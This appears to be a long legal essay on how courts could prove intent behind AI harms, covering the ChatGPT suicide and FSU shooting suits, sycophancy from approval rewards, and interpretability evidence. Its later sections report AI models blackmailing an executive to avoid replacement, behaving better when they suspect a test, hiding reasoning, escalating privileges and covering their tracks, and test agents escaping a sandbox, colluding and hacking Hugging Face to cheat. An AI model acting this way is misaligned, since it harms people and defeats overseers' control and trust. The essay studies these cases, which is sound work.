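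The boundary matters less for the law than it seems, because nobody proposes to punish simple devices such as thermostats. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models have no real intentions. Keshet also argues that their apparent intentions are derived rather than their own, and that picking words partly at random is not making a choice. If Keshet is right, holding a model morally responsible would be a mistake. The decoy test would still be just as informative, since it shows which result an action depended on and leaves the responsibility with people.

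### The jury's role

English judges have generally refused to define intention for jurors. In *R v Moloney* (1985), Lord Bridge said judges should leave it to "the jury's good sense". Using a formula to decide whether a defendant intended harm would conflict with this, and with *Woollin*, which at most sets out when jurors may find intention from foresight.

An expert could still present the test as evidence. The trial judge in *Moloney* had told the jury that "you cannot take the top of a man's head off" and see his intention, so they would have to infer it from what he did and said. An expert can come much closer to seeing a planner's intention by running the same decision again with one result removed. Jurors could hear that the car would have swerved even if nobody had been at risk, and that the trading program would not have placed the decoy order if no other traders could see it. In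 the car's case, they would still have to decide whether anything justified the swerve, and what the engineers understood when they set the penalty for an injury at 50.

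## Training objectives as evidence in the chatbot injury suits

People suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's conversations want to use the company's training choices to prove what it intended. OpenAI's engineers shaped ChatGPT's replies indirectly, by rewarding some answers over others during training. An expert therefore can't point to a number that they assigned to an injury, as one could after examining a car's planner. Two of the best-known disputes concern the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, and a mass shooting at Florida State University.

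### Training on human approval

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company trains its models. Engineers start with a model that has already learned to produce text and train it on examples of ideal answers. They then have it respond to a prompt, rate the responses with several reward signals, and adjust the model to make highly rated responses more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave. The engineers decide how much each signal counts.

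On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A made-up example shows what such a change can do. Suppose a user wants to resign in a rage, and the model writes a frank reply and a flattering one:

| Reply | Main reward | User approval | Total if only the main reward counts | Total if each counts for half |
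|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

The new weighting shifts training from favouring the frank reply to favouring the flattering one, although nobody asked for flattery and the main reward still counts against it.

OpenAI said that several changes in a model update had each looked beneficial but together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). It said the updated model validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

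OpenAI's standard tests of the update looked good, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific pre-release test for sycophancy and launched the update anyway. It began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release.

This account comes from OpenAI, which had good reason to present the problem as a mistake. The quick withdrawal supports that account, as does the Model Spec, which discouraged sycophancy. But OpenAI also disclosed that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while".

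That disclosure may matter more in court than the update. Raine died on 11 April 2025 and the Florida shooting took place on 17 April, both before the update, so it cannot have contributed to either. Lawyers in both disputes nevertheless quote OpenAI's admission, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that with the April update GPT-4o "skewed toward responses that were overly supportive but disingenuous". Records of the earlier discussions would be much better evidence of what OpenAI knew before the two events.

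### Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine started using ChatGPT regularly for schoolwork in September 2024 and later told it about his suicidal thoughts. After he died by suicide, his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in August 2025. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, alleges that ChatGPT gave him information about suicide methods, urged him to hide his plans from his family and offered to help with a farewell letter. OpenAI replied that a full reading of his chats shows that ChatGPT did not cause his death. It said that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

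The parents amended their complaint in October 2025. Their lawyers said this changed the theory of the case from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages, TIME (2025) reported. TIME added that the parents would have to prove that OpenAI was aware of the risks and disregarded them. That describes recklessness. The seven claims in the amended complaint cover defective design, failure to warn, negligence, unfair business practices and wrongful death, and none is for an intentional tort.

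The new label matters mainly for punitive damages. California allows them for "malice", which covers intent to injure but also "willful and conscious disregard" of other people's safety. To win them against a company, a claimant must show that an officer, director or managing agent had that state of mind or approved the conduct. This helps explain why the parents' allegations focus on Altman.

The amended complaint relies heavily on changes to OpenAI's written rules:

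| Date | Rule on self-harm, as the parents describe it |
|---|---|
| From July 2022 | ChatGPT should refuse requests for self-harm content, for example by saying "I can't answer that" |
| May 2024 | It should give users space to feel heard, encourage them to find support, and "not change or quit the conversation" |
| February 2025 | OpenAI moves self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking "extra care in risky situations" |

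Somebody had to write and approve these changes, so they are good evidence of a deliberate choice. The parents say OpenAI made that choice to keep users talking. They point out that OpenAI continued to require refusals for copyrighted material, and that their son's use of ChatGPT rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to more than 300 by April. The rise fits their theory, but his condition could also have been getting worse for other reasons.

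The rules are more ambiguous than the parents suggest. The parents say the 2022 rule barred any discussion of suicide, but the definition they quote covers content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, which need not include a teenager describing how he feels. The later rules instructed ChatGPT to offer crisis resources, and the February 2025 version prohibited it from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT behaved as the parents allege, it broke OpenAI's rules. OpenAI could also argue that a person in crisis may be worse off if the chatbot refuses to talk.

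To choose between these explanations, a jury would need to know why OpenAI changed the rules. Advice from a suicide prevention specialist to make the change would support OpenAI, while a product manager's complaint that refusals were shortening conversations would support the parents. The February 2025 rules already help the parents by showing that someone at OpenAI had recognised this type of danger two months before Raine died. In those rules, OpenAI warned that the model might cause harm simply by following instructions, for example by telling a user how to self-harm. The warning does not show how likely that person thought the harm was.

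The parents also allege that Altman moved GPT-4o's launch up to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, cutting months of planned safety testing to a week. When safety staff asked for more time, he allegedly overruled them personally. That decision would be some of the strongest evidence in the case if the staff had told him what they feared, but weaker evidence if they had only asked for time to run unspecified tests.

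The test results don't show when OpenAI learned that its safeguards were weaker in long conversations. In tests of how it handled requests for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% on single messages but 73.5% in longer conversations. OpenAI published the lower score in August 2025, four months after Raine's death. If it had a similar result before April 2025, its managers may have known that the safeguards often failed in the kind of conversation he was having. If it had never run such a test, the omission is evidence of negligence, since OpenAI knew that people had long conversations with ChatGPT. Later in August, the company wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could be less reliable in long interactions. It did not say when it had learned this, though the parents treat the statement as a confession.

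OpenAI's figure of 100 referrals to help makes it very unlikely that anyone there wanted to harm users like Raine. The figure is weaker evidence against recklessness, because a company can know that its chatbot recommends a helpline early in a conversation but gives dangerous answers later.

Judges have so far made procedural rulings in the related cases, without deciding what OpenAI knew. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports that a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits against OpenAI, including the Raines', in January 2026. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that in April a federal judge ruled that the overlapping state lawsuits did not justify dismissing or pausing another case, about a man who killed his mother and himself.

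### Florida and the university shooting

Two people died and six were injured in the Florida State University shooting. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, alleges that ChatGPT told the gunman when the student union was busiest, discussed how many victims would attract national attention, and, minutes before he opened fire, explained how his handgun worked. Florida is suing several OpenAI companies and Altman over this and many other harms, including suicides and the collection of children's data, and accuses Altman personally of "reckless and willful conduct".

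Under Florida's consumer protection law, a company acts wilfully if it knew or should have known that it was deceiving consumers or treating them unfairly. "Should have known" is a negligence standard, so a court could find that OpenAI acted wilfully, and fine it up to $10,000 per violation, without finding that anyone there knew of a danger. The gross negligence claim requires more, as it did in the Tesla case, because the company must have consciously disregarded people's safety or been indifferent to it.

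Florida's evidence that OpenAI knew of the danger varies in quality. OpenAI conceded in its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 that the model might, when given unsafe input, give "advice on committing crimes". This is the kind of harm at issue, although OpenAI didn't report how often it happened. Florida also quotes Altman's 2015 remark that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but believing that some future AI might destroy humanity doesn't show awareness that ChatGPT might help a gunman choose a time and place.

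Altman's remarks at a conference on the day Raine died could help either side. He said that OpenAI learned to build safe systems by releasing them and getting feedback "while the stakes are relatively low". Florida reads this as a preference for learning from releases over safety guardrails, and says the stakes are not low. But if Altman sincerely believed the stakes were low, he was not consciously disregarding a grave risk, unless someone had already given him evidence that he was wrong.

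Florida also alleges that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be sycophantic so that people would talk to it for longer. It cites a former OpenAI safety researcher who examined the chats of Allan Brooks, a Canadian whom ChatGPT convinced that he had made a mathematical breakthrough. The researcher found that ChatGPT agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. Prosecutors in the Coscia spoofing case combined similar statistics with testimony from the programmer about what Coscia had asked for. The figures from Brooks's chats don't show that anyone at OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to flatter him.

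Victims of the shooting have brought their own suits. Reese Gourley, a survivor, sued in August 2026 (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*). OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss one woman's case, arguing that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It also argues that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information, and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*).

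OpenAI's point about the gunman's plans resembles its successful defence in the Walters defamation case, since no employee normally reads a conversation as it happens. This is a good answer to a claim that OpenAI knowingly helped this gunman. It doesn't fully answer a negligence claim, because only the kind of harm has to be foreseeable. It also wouldn't fully answer a recklessness claim if tests had shown that ChatGPT often kept helping users whose questions pointed to an attack, because OpenAI's staff could then have known about the danger without hearing of the man.

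*When The AI Says To Kill* (McHugh, 2026) compares the chatbot suits with an older suit against Paladin Press, which published a manual for contract killers. A murderer followed at least 20 of the manual's instructions in 1993, and the victims' families sued the publisher for aiding and abetting. Paladin conceded, for the purposes of an early ruling, that it intended to help criminals, and it later settled. OpenAI has made no such concession, so the FSU plaintiffs would have to prove any such intent from the company's records.

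In September 2026, a federal judge sent Florida's own case back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). The decision was about which court should hear the case.

### From a reward to the developer's state of mind

A company that rewards a model for keeping people in conversation wants them to keep talking. The reward is about the most direct proof of purpose there is, because engineers wrote it to produce that result. However, in its account, OpenAI mentions a reward for approval and doesn't mention one for the length of conversations. These rewards differ because a user may give a thumbs-up to a short answer and leave.

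Plaintiffs should also look at how OpenAI chose which models to release. Before a launch, it tests a new version on a small number of users and examines their ratings, preferences and "usage patterns". If managers regularly release the version people use most, they are selecting for engagement even if the training rewards don't include it. Altman denied this aim in October 2025, writing that ChatGPT would act like a friend only if users wanted that, and "not because we are usage-maxxing". Plaintiffs could check his statement against the release records.

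Even clear proof that OpenAI's purpose was engagement would not prove a purpose to harm. OpenAI would obviously have preferred the same engagement without any deaths, so the deaths were at most a side effect. Emotional dependence is a harder case. The Raines allege that OpenAI designed GPT-4o to make users dependent, through human-like expressions of sympathy and a memory of personal details that was on by default. If managers expected dependence to make people use ChatGPT more, then dependence was a means to engagement, and the company intended it. A jury could accept this and still find that nobody intended a suicide.

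To connect the reward to a death or injury, plaintiffs need evidence that someone at the company knew that such harm was substantially certain or consciously disregarded the risk. Say a developer tests two versions of a chatbot on 1,000 simulated conversations with people in crisis. The old version gives a dangerous answer in five of them and the new one in 40, but people use the new one 3% more. What a release of the new version proves depends on what the managers knew:

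- If nobody ran the test, the developer may have been negligent.
- If a manager read the results and released the new version for the extra 3%, a jury could find recklessness.
- If the manager released it because the old version refused to talk to most people in crisis, the risk might have been justifiable.

The manager might also calculate that a million such conversations would produce about 40,000 dangerous answers. That comes closer to knowledge, and *OpenAI Faces New Allegations in Teen’s Death*, by Harrison Dupré, reports that the Raines' side has said it expects to prove OpenAI acted with "full knowledge" that its decisions would lead to deaths. But a dangerous answer does not always lead to an injury, and American tort law does not readily treat a statistical certainty about unknown victims as an intention to injure each of them. The plaintiffs therefore have a more realistic chance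 of proving recklessness.

The parents also quote Altman's estimate that about 1,500 people a week had probably talked about suicide with ChatGPT and "still died". The estimate is weak evidence of what he knew before their son's death, because he made it afterward and it includes people ChatGPT failed to save as well as any it harmed.

Four kinds of document would be the most useful:

| Document | What it could prove | Its main weakness |
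|---|---|---|
| Reward definitions and weights, with their history | What the developer wanted more of, and what it gave up to get it | They rarely mention the harm |
| Test results from before the release | That the danger was known, and how large it was | The people who approved the release may not have read them |
| Proposals for safeguards that managers rejected | That the developer could have reduced the risk, and at what cost | Managers may have rejected a proposal because it would not have worked |
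| Messages about the trade-off between safety and use | Why the developer accepted the risk | A junior employee's opinion may not be the company's |

The messages are the most valuable evidence because they can show that one person had both the benefit and the danger in mind. The Raines and Florida both quote an OpenAI employee's complaint that the company planned the GPT-4o launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch," which suggests haste. Evidence that the planners had received a test result showing the model was unsafe would be far more damaging.

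### The objective and what the model learns

A training objective is weaker evidence of the model's intent than of the developer's. An engineer who rewards approval probably wants approval, but a model trained on that reward may not be trying to get it. Training strengthens whatever tendencies produced highly rated answers. In the example of the angry employee, the model might have learned to agree with the user, to sound warm, or to encourage bold decisions. All three could earn the same reward during training but would lead to different replies when a user talks about suicide. A model that had learned to sound warm could still urge the user to tell a parent, while one that had learned to agree might not.

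The April 2025 update was a less clear-cut example than the CoinRun program that ran past its coin, but it also produced behaviour that no reward specified and that OpenAI's rules discouraged. An expert witness who said that ChatGPT "wanted" approval because OpenAI had rewarded it for winning approval would be guessing. To find out, the expert would have to test how the model behaves when agreeing with the user and winning the user's approval require different replies.

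The reverse inference, from a chatbot's behaviour to its developer's intent, is just as risky. If training can instil aims that nobody specified, the behaviour alone cannot show what the developer intended. A jury may still be tempted to conclude, if ChatGPT encouraged a boy's despair, that OpenAI trained it to do that.

This argument protects a developer less once the developer has seen the behaviour. In a post on 2 May 2025, OpenAI wrote that the withdrawn update had raised concerns about mental health and emotional over-reliance, and that people were using ChatGPT for "deeply personal advice" far more than they had a year earlier. Someone injured by a sycophantic reply after that date can use the post to show that OpenAI knew of this type of danger. The Raines and the victims of the Florida shooting were harmed before the post appeared, so they need documents from before April 2025.

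## What experiments on model reasoning and internals can prove

Training rewards can't establish what a model such as ChatGPT was aiming at, so an expert has to experiment on the model itself. Four findings could matter to a court: that the model represented the harm, that it had an alternative, that the harm influenced its choice, and that it represented the act as forbidden. These findings can show what kind of system a developer released and, if the developer ran the experiments before anyone was hurt, what the developer knew.

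### The blackmail experiments

Anthropic published the best-known experiments of this kind in 2025. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. A model could learn from the emails that an executive was about to replace it, that the company was abandoning the goal in the model's instructions, and that the executive was having an affair. Nobody told the models to threaten anyone. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

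When the researchers removed both the replacement and the conflict over goals, nearly all the models stopped blackmailing. The models were therefore responding to those facts, not blackmailing whenever they found a secret.

In another version, Claude Opus 4 had to consider whether the situation was real before acting. It chose blackmail in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. The difference may mean that the model behaved well when it thought somebody was watching, as a prosecutor might argue. But the researchers didn't control what the model believed in each run, and a run already heading towards blackmail may have been more likely to produce the statement that the situation was real.

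These rates were measured on models from mid-2025 in a scenario designed to elicit blackmail. The scenario is still useful because researchers have since examined it with better methods.

### Evidence that the model represented the harm

If the model's written reasoning includes a sentence about how the executive would react to the threat, the model had represented that reaction before it sent the email. But the absence of a harm from the reasoning is much weaker evidence that the model hadn't represented it.

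Anthropic tested this in another 2025 study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues. They gave models multiple-choice questions with a hint about the answer and looked at the cases where the hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. They also trained models in settings where a flaw in the scoring rewarded wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most settings they mentioned it less than 2% of the time. Some wrote a false justification for the wrong answer instead.

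Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning on ordinary questions too. Research reviewed in *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models that write out long reasoning before answering do better than others. *Lie to Me* adds that a model's reasoning can appear faithful and still omit a key factor.

In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied how a hint affects a model's answer when the model's reasoning doesn't mention it. They took reasoning that a model had produced with a hint, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", and copied the beginning of it into a prompt without the hint. The model became more likely to give the hinted answer, and the effect usually grew as they copied more of the reasoning. The hint had slightly changed many ordinary decisions in the reasoning, including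 how often the model stopped to reconsider (the word "Wait" appeared 30% less often). No single sentence was responsible for the effect, so a lawyer searching such a text for one incriminating sentence would not find it.

An expert can also look for signs of the harm in the model's internals. A probe is a classifier that reads a concept from internal activity. Researchers run the model on texts that involve the concept and texts that don't, record the activity as a long list of numbers, and find the weights that best separate the two groups. For a new text, the probe's score is

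score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

where the h's are the model's internal activity and the w's are the probe's weights. A high score suggests that the concept is present.

Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) used a simpler version of this method in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling each of 171 emotions, averaged the model's internal activity for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. To check that the results reflected more than word choice, they gave the model messages that differed only in how much Tylenol the user had taken. The score for "afraid" rose as the dose approached a fatal level. Evidence like this could help show that a chatbot's internal activity reflected a danger to a user even if its reply didn't mention one.

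A probe can give a false positive. In the blackmail scenario, the score for "desperate" rose when the model read the executive's pleading emails, before it had decided anything. An expert would need to show that the signal appeared when the model chose its action and was related to that action. A negative result is also unreliable, because a probe can detect only the concepts that researchers have found.

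### Rerunning the situation

The simplest way to find out whether a model had an alternative is to run the same situation again. Anthropic's summary of the emotion research reports that an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of similar scenarios, and that the released version rarely does so. The early version did something else in the other 78%, so it evidently had alternatives. A rate of 100% wouldn't prove that it had none, since a system firmly set on blackmail would also choose it every time. In that case, the expert would have to check whether the model's tools allowed a harmless action, such as sending an ordinary email of protest.

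Reruns are more informative if the expert changes one fact. Suppose an agent threatens the executive in 60 of 100 runs, but in only 5 of 100 when the affair is already public and the threat is useless. Even if those 5 would have happened either way, about 55 of the 60 threats depended on the secret. The chance that a threat picked at random from the 60 depended on it is at least about 92%. American courts have used similar arithmetic in lawsuits over drugs and toxic chemicals, where some judges treat a doubled risk as enough to show that the product probably caused the plaintiff's illness.

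The rate at which an agent causes harm is, on its own, weak evidence about any single run. It matters more for whether the developer took an unreasonable risk than for what the agent was aiming at in one run. A developer's failure to reproduce an accident also proves little. If an agent does something harmful once in 1,000 runs, the chance of seeing no harm in 100 reruns is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%.

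Models also sometimes detect that they are being tested. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, which it released only to selected partners, reports signs of this in 7.6% of the model's turns during automated safety tests. In most of those turns, the model didn't mention that it was being tested. In ordinary coding sessions, the figure was about 0.3%. When researchers took an earlier version and suppressed its internal activity associated with being tested, misbehaviour increased modestly, mainly because the model cooperated more with harmful requests. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use internally, again with only modest effects on behaviour.

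An expert can make the model less likely to detect a test by starting from the log of the real incident. If the text is identical up to the moment of choice, it contains no more signs of a test than the original did. Any fact the expert changes has to fit the rest of the log, or it may reveal the experiment.

### Evidence that the harm played a part in the choice

To show that a model acted in order to cause a harm, an expert needs evidence that the prospect of the harm affected the model's choice, as in the formal tests of intention for cars and trading programs. A probe alone can't show this, because even an accurate probe may find activity that accompanies a decision without influencing it.

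Information that researchers can read from a model's internals may not reliably affect its behaviour. *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) describes a probe that accounted for about 80% of the variation in how a model handled risk, but altering the activity the probe had identified did not change that behaviour. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) reports a less extreme case, in which researchers could read a model's beliefs about its opponent in a game, but correcting those beliefs changed the model's strategy only unreliably.

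In both studies, researchers intervene by altering the model's internal activity and checking whether its action changes. A common method is to add a multiple of the probe's weights to that activity while the model is working. In the blackmail scenario, adding the "desperate" pattern made blackmail more frequent, and adding the "calm" pattern made it less frequent. This shows that those patterns can influence the choice, whereas a probe would have shown only that desperation and blackmail tended to occur together.

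Strengthening the desperation pattern doesn't show that the model wanted to hurt the executive, because the pattern represents desperation rather than harm to the executive. It also doesn't show how much the pattern mattered in a normal run, because the researchers may have made it stronger than it would ever be naturally. A more relevant experiment is to rerun the scenario with the executive's affair already public.

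Researchers can also intervene on a model's written reasoning. Macar and colleagues collected runs in which four openly available models used blackmail. They removed one sentence of reasoning at a time, had the model continue from that point 100 times, and recorded how the outcomes changed. If the model expressed the same idea again later, they removed that too.

Sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" had almost no effect on the outcome. They were also the easiest kind to remove, since the idea usually did not reappear after a few attempts. Sentences in which the model planned the threat had more influence. The sentence about survival is some of the weakest evidence in the text of why the model acted, although a prosecutor would naturally want to read it to a jury.

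Macar and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that self-preservation doesn't meaningfully drive the blackmail. Deleting the model's sentence about survival leaves in place the emails about its replacement, which may influence its choice even if the sentence doesn't. In Anthropic's original experiments, removing both the replacement and the conflict over goals almost eliminated the blackmail. Those experiments removed two facts at once and used partly different models, so they don't prove a survival motive either.

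The effect of editing a model's reasoning also depends on where the inserted text comes from. When Macar and colleagues inserted their own sentences to discourage blackmail, little changed. When they instead chose sentences with a similar meaning from the model's own alternative continuations, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely. An expert who inserted "this would be illegal" and saw no effect might therefore wrongly conclude that the model was indifferent to the law.

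### Evidence that the model registered the act as forbidden

Most crimes don't require the defendant to know the act is illegal, but some require wilfulness, and hiding an act is often evidence that the person knew it was wrong. The strongest published evidence of something similar in a model is in the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic's researchers used two main tools. One picks out features, which are patterns of internal activity that the researchers label by the texts that trigger them. The other is an "activation verbalizer", a second model trained to describe internal activity in words.

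In one episode, an early version of Mythos Preview had to edit files it had no permission to change. It found a way to insert code into a configuration file that would run with greater privileges, and described the approach as "sneaky". It made the code delete itself after running, with a comment that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. During this step, features linked to concealment and manipulation were active, and the verbalizer's output for it was "cleanup to avoid detection".

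In another episode, the model had instructions not to read certain database records because they contained the answer to its task. While fixing an unrelated problem, it ran a search that was too broad and returned the answer. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, which suggests that it found the answer by accident. Features linked to cheating became active once it had seen the answer. The model then submitted the answer without saying where it came from, and gave a wider margin of error than it needed so that the result wouldn't look suspicious.

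Internal evidence could help a court in a case like the second episode, because it separates an innocent mistake from the concealment that followed. The model's written reasoning about the margin of error supports the same conclusion, so that conclusion doesn't depend on the researchers' labels. Anthropic found such cover-ups in only a few early transcripts and saw none in the model's final version. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its later model Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions for a user, with internal signs that it was aware of breaking rules.

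However, feature labels can mislead. During training, a bug left Mythos Preview without the tool it needed to delete some files, so it emptied them instead. A feature labelled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" became active. Emptying the files was a valid solution, but a juror who heard only the label would think the model had confessed to something serious.

A feature can also represent a rule violation without showing that the model thought the violation was wrong. When a safety filter blocked a dangerous setting in a script, the model planned to have the user add the setting later. Features for evasion and policy violation were active, but the verbalizer's output described the workaround as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the model had represented the workaround as bypassing a check, but not as wrong.

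An intervention can be just as easy to misread. In one session, the model searched a computer's memory for login credentials while a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active. When researchers weakened the feature, the model did the job by ordinary means. When they strengthened it, the model usually refused to continue. According to Anthropic, the feature carries both the idea of the risky action and a warning against it. An expert who saw only the effect of weakening the feature might infer that the danger had attracted the model, and would have to test a range of strengths to discover that the feature also carries a warning.

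### Expert evidence and proposed Rule 707

In American federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires the party calling an expert to show that the testimony will probably help the jury, has enough facts behind it, and applies reliable methods reliably. Under *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), judges can also consider whether anyone has tested the method, whether other specialists have reviewed it, how often it is wrong, and whether the field accepts it.

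Reruns should meet this standard most easily because the method is simple, the other side can repeat it, and ordinary statistics give the margin of error. Interventions could reasonably meet it if the expert includes controls, such as altering the activity in random directions. The verbalizer's descriptions are much weaker evidence because Anthropic concedes that the tool may invent details. Anthropic regards a concept as solidly established if the tool mentions it consistently, but this researcher's rule of thumb doesn't provide an error rate.

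To measure an error rate, researchers need models whose aims they already know. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks and colleagues, 2025), Anthropic trained a model to give whatever answers it predicted the scoring system used in training would favour, including answers that exploited the system's flaws. Four teams then investigated the model without being told its objective. The three teams with access to its weights and training data found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model as a customer would, did not.

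That result is encouraging, but four teams are too few to give an error rate. All four also knew there was something to find, whereas an expert in a lawsuit may be looking for an aim that doesn't exist. The result suggests, too, that a plaintiff's expert with only a customer's access is at a serious disadvantage.

Most of the evidence about Claude's internals comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude, and an opponent would point this out. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that Anthropic states some conclusions about another model more confidently than its methods justify. One objection is that the models evaluating Claude are mostly from the same family, so they may agree because they share assumptions.

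A proposed Rule 707 would apply Rule 702's reliability tests to some AI output that a party presents without an expert. The judges' advisory committee on evidence published a draft for comment in August 2025. It revised the text in May 2026 but decided not to recommend it yet, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). The committee above it sent the proposal back for further study in June, according to Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules*. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported in August that the advisory committee planned a small conference for the autumn and that the American Bar Association opposed the rule as redundant. Any version is more than three years from taking effect, according to Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026).

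Draft Rule 707 would matter less here than its title suggests. A researcher who testifies about reruns or probes is an expert, so Rule 702 already applies. An agent's log is usually evidence of what the agent did, not an expert opinion. Rule 707 might apply if a lawyer offered the verbalizer's descriptions through a technician who only ran the program. The revised draft would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the program works. If nobody could explain it, the judge should usually exclude the output, unless tests showed a low error rate.

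Even without the draft rule, judges can apply the questions in its explanatory note to an expert's experiments under Rule 702. They can ask whether anyone has validated the system in similar circumstances, what records it keeps and deletes, whether others can reproduce the output, and whether independent evaluators have access.

### Records needed after an incident

An expert can do very little of this without the right records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, list what developers, and the companies that deploy their agents, should keep. The most useful items are these:

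| Record | What an expert could do with it |
|---|---|
| Complete inputs, including hidden instructions, user messages, web pages and tool results | Rerun the situation and change one fact at a time |
| Written reasoning, actions and timestamps | Find where the harmful plan appeared and restart the model from there |
| The exact model version | Test the model that caused the harm, not its successor |
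| Settings, such as the amount of randomness and the random seed | Reproduce the original conditions and perhaps the original run |
| Change logs for the model and the surrounding software | Check whether a recent update introduced the behaviour |
| The state of each tool, and any errors | Rule out a failure of the tool |

Developers may delete some of these records before anyone sues. Ezell and colleagues report that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI also let some approved customers have their data deleted immediately. Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping complete logs for an initial period that is longer for agents doing risky work, such as making financial decisions, and that is extended after an incident. An injured person may need more than 30 days to find a lawyer, though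 privacy is a good reason not to keep everything forever.

If a developer keeps the complete text and the exact weights, an expert can feed the text back through the model and recalculate its internal activity almost exactly, even though the model originally chose its words partly at random. The developer therefore doesn't need to store that activity. The expert does need much closer access to the model than a customer has. Ezell and colleagues suggest that after severe incidents, developers could let investigators work on their premises or give them a secure connection to the model's internals. If the developer has deleted the weights, the expert can still read the log but can't test whether the reasons in it affected what the model did.

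## The 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for AI developers. They were trying to cheat on the test. The broadcaster KQED said that OpenAI had told the models to hack but had "not told [them] to leave the building". The break-in left almost every kind of evidence a court could want, but it is still hard to name a person who committed the crime of hacking. The evidence includes the agents' written reasoning, an account of what their training had rewarded, and a record of what OpenAI's staff noticed beforehand.

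### The test and the break-in

The test, called ExploitGym, measures how well a model can turn a security flaw into a working attack. Each agent had to attack a practice program through one specified flaw and bring back a secret code as proof. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do. It intended each agent to work alone and without unrestricted access to the internet.

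On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible left a note for other agents on a shared internal software service. About 1,200 agents eventually found this improvised message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files through it, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

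Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the secret codes without doing the tasks. They did not submit the codes, because they believed an automated grader would read the record of their work and disqualify them. OpenAI used no such grader, so the agents could have had perfect scores. Instead, about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to look for information about the supposed grader.

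According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents reached parts of Hugging Face's production systems, obtained credentials and limited internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face locked them out on 13 July and announced the intrusion three days later. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly the next day.

### What the agents wrote

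Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI's offices and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. They took no payment, though OpenAI could remove confidential information from their report.

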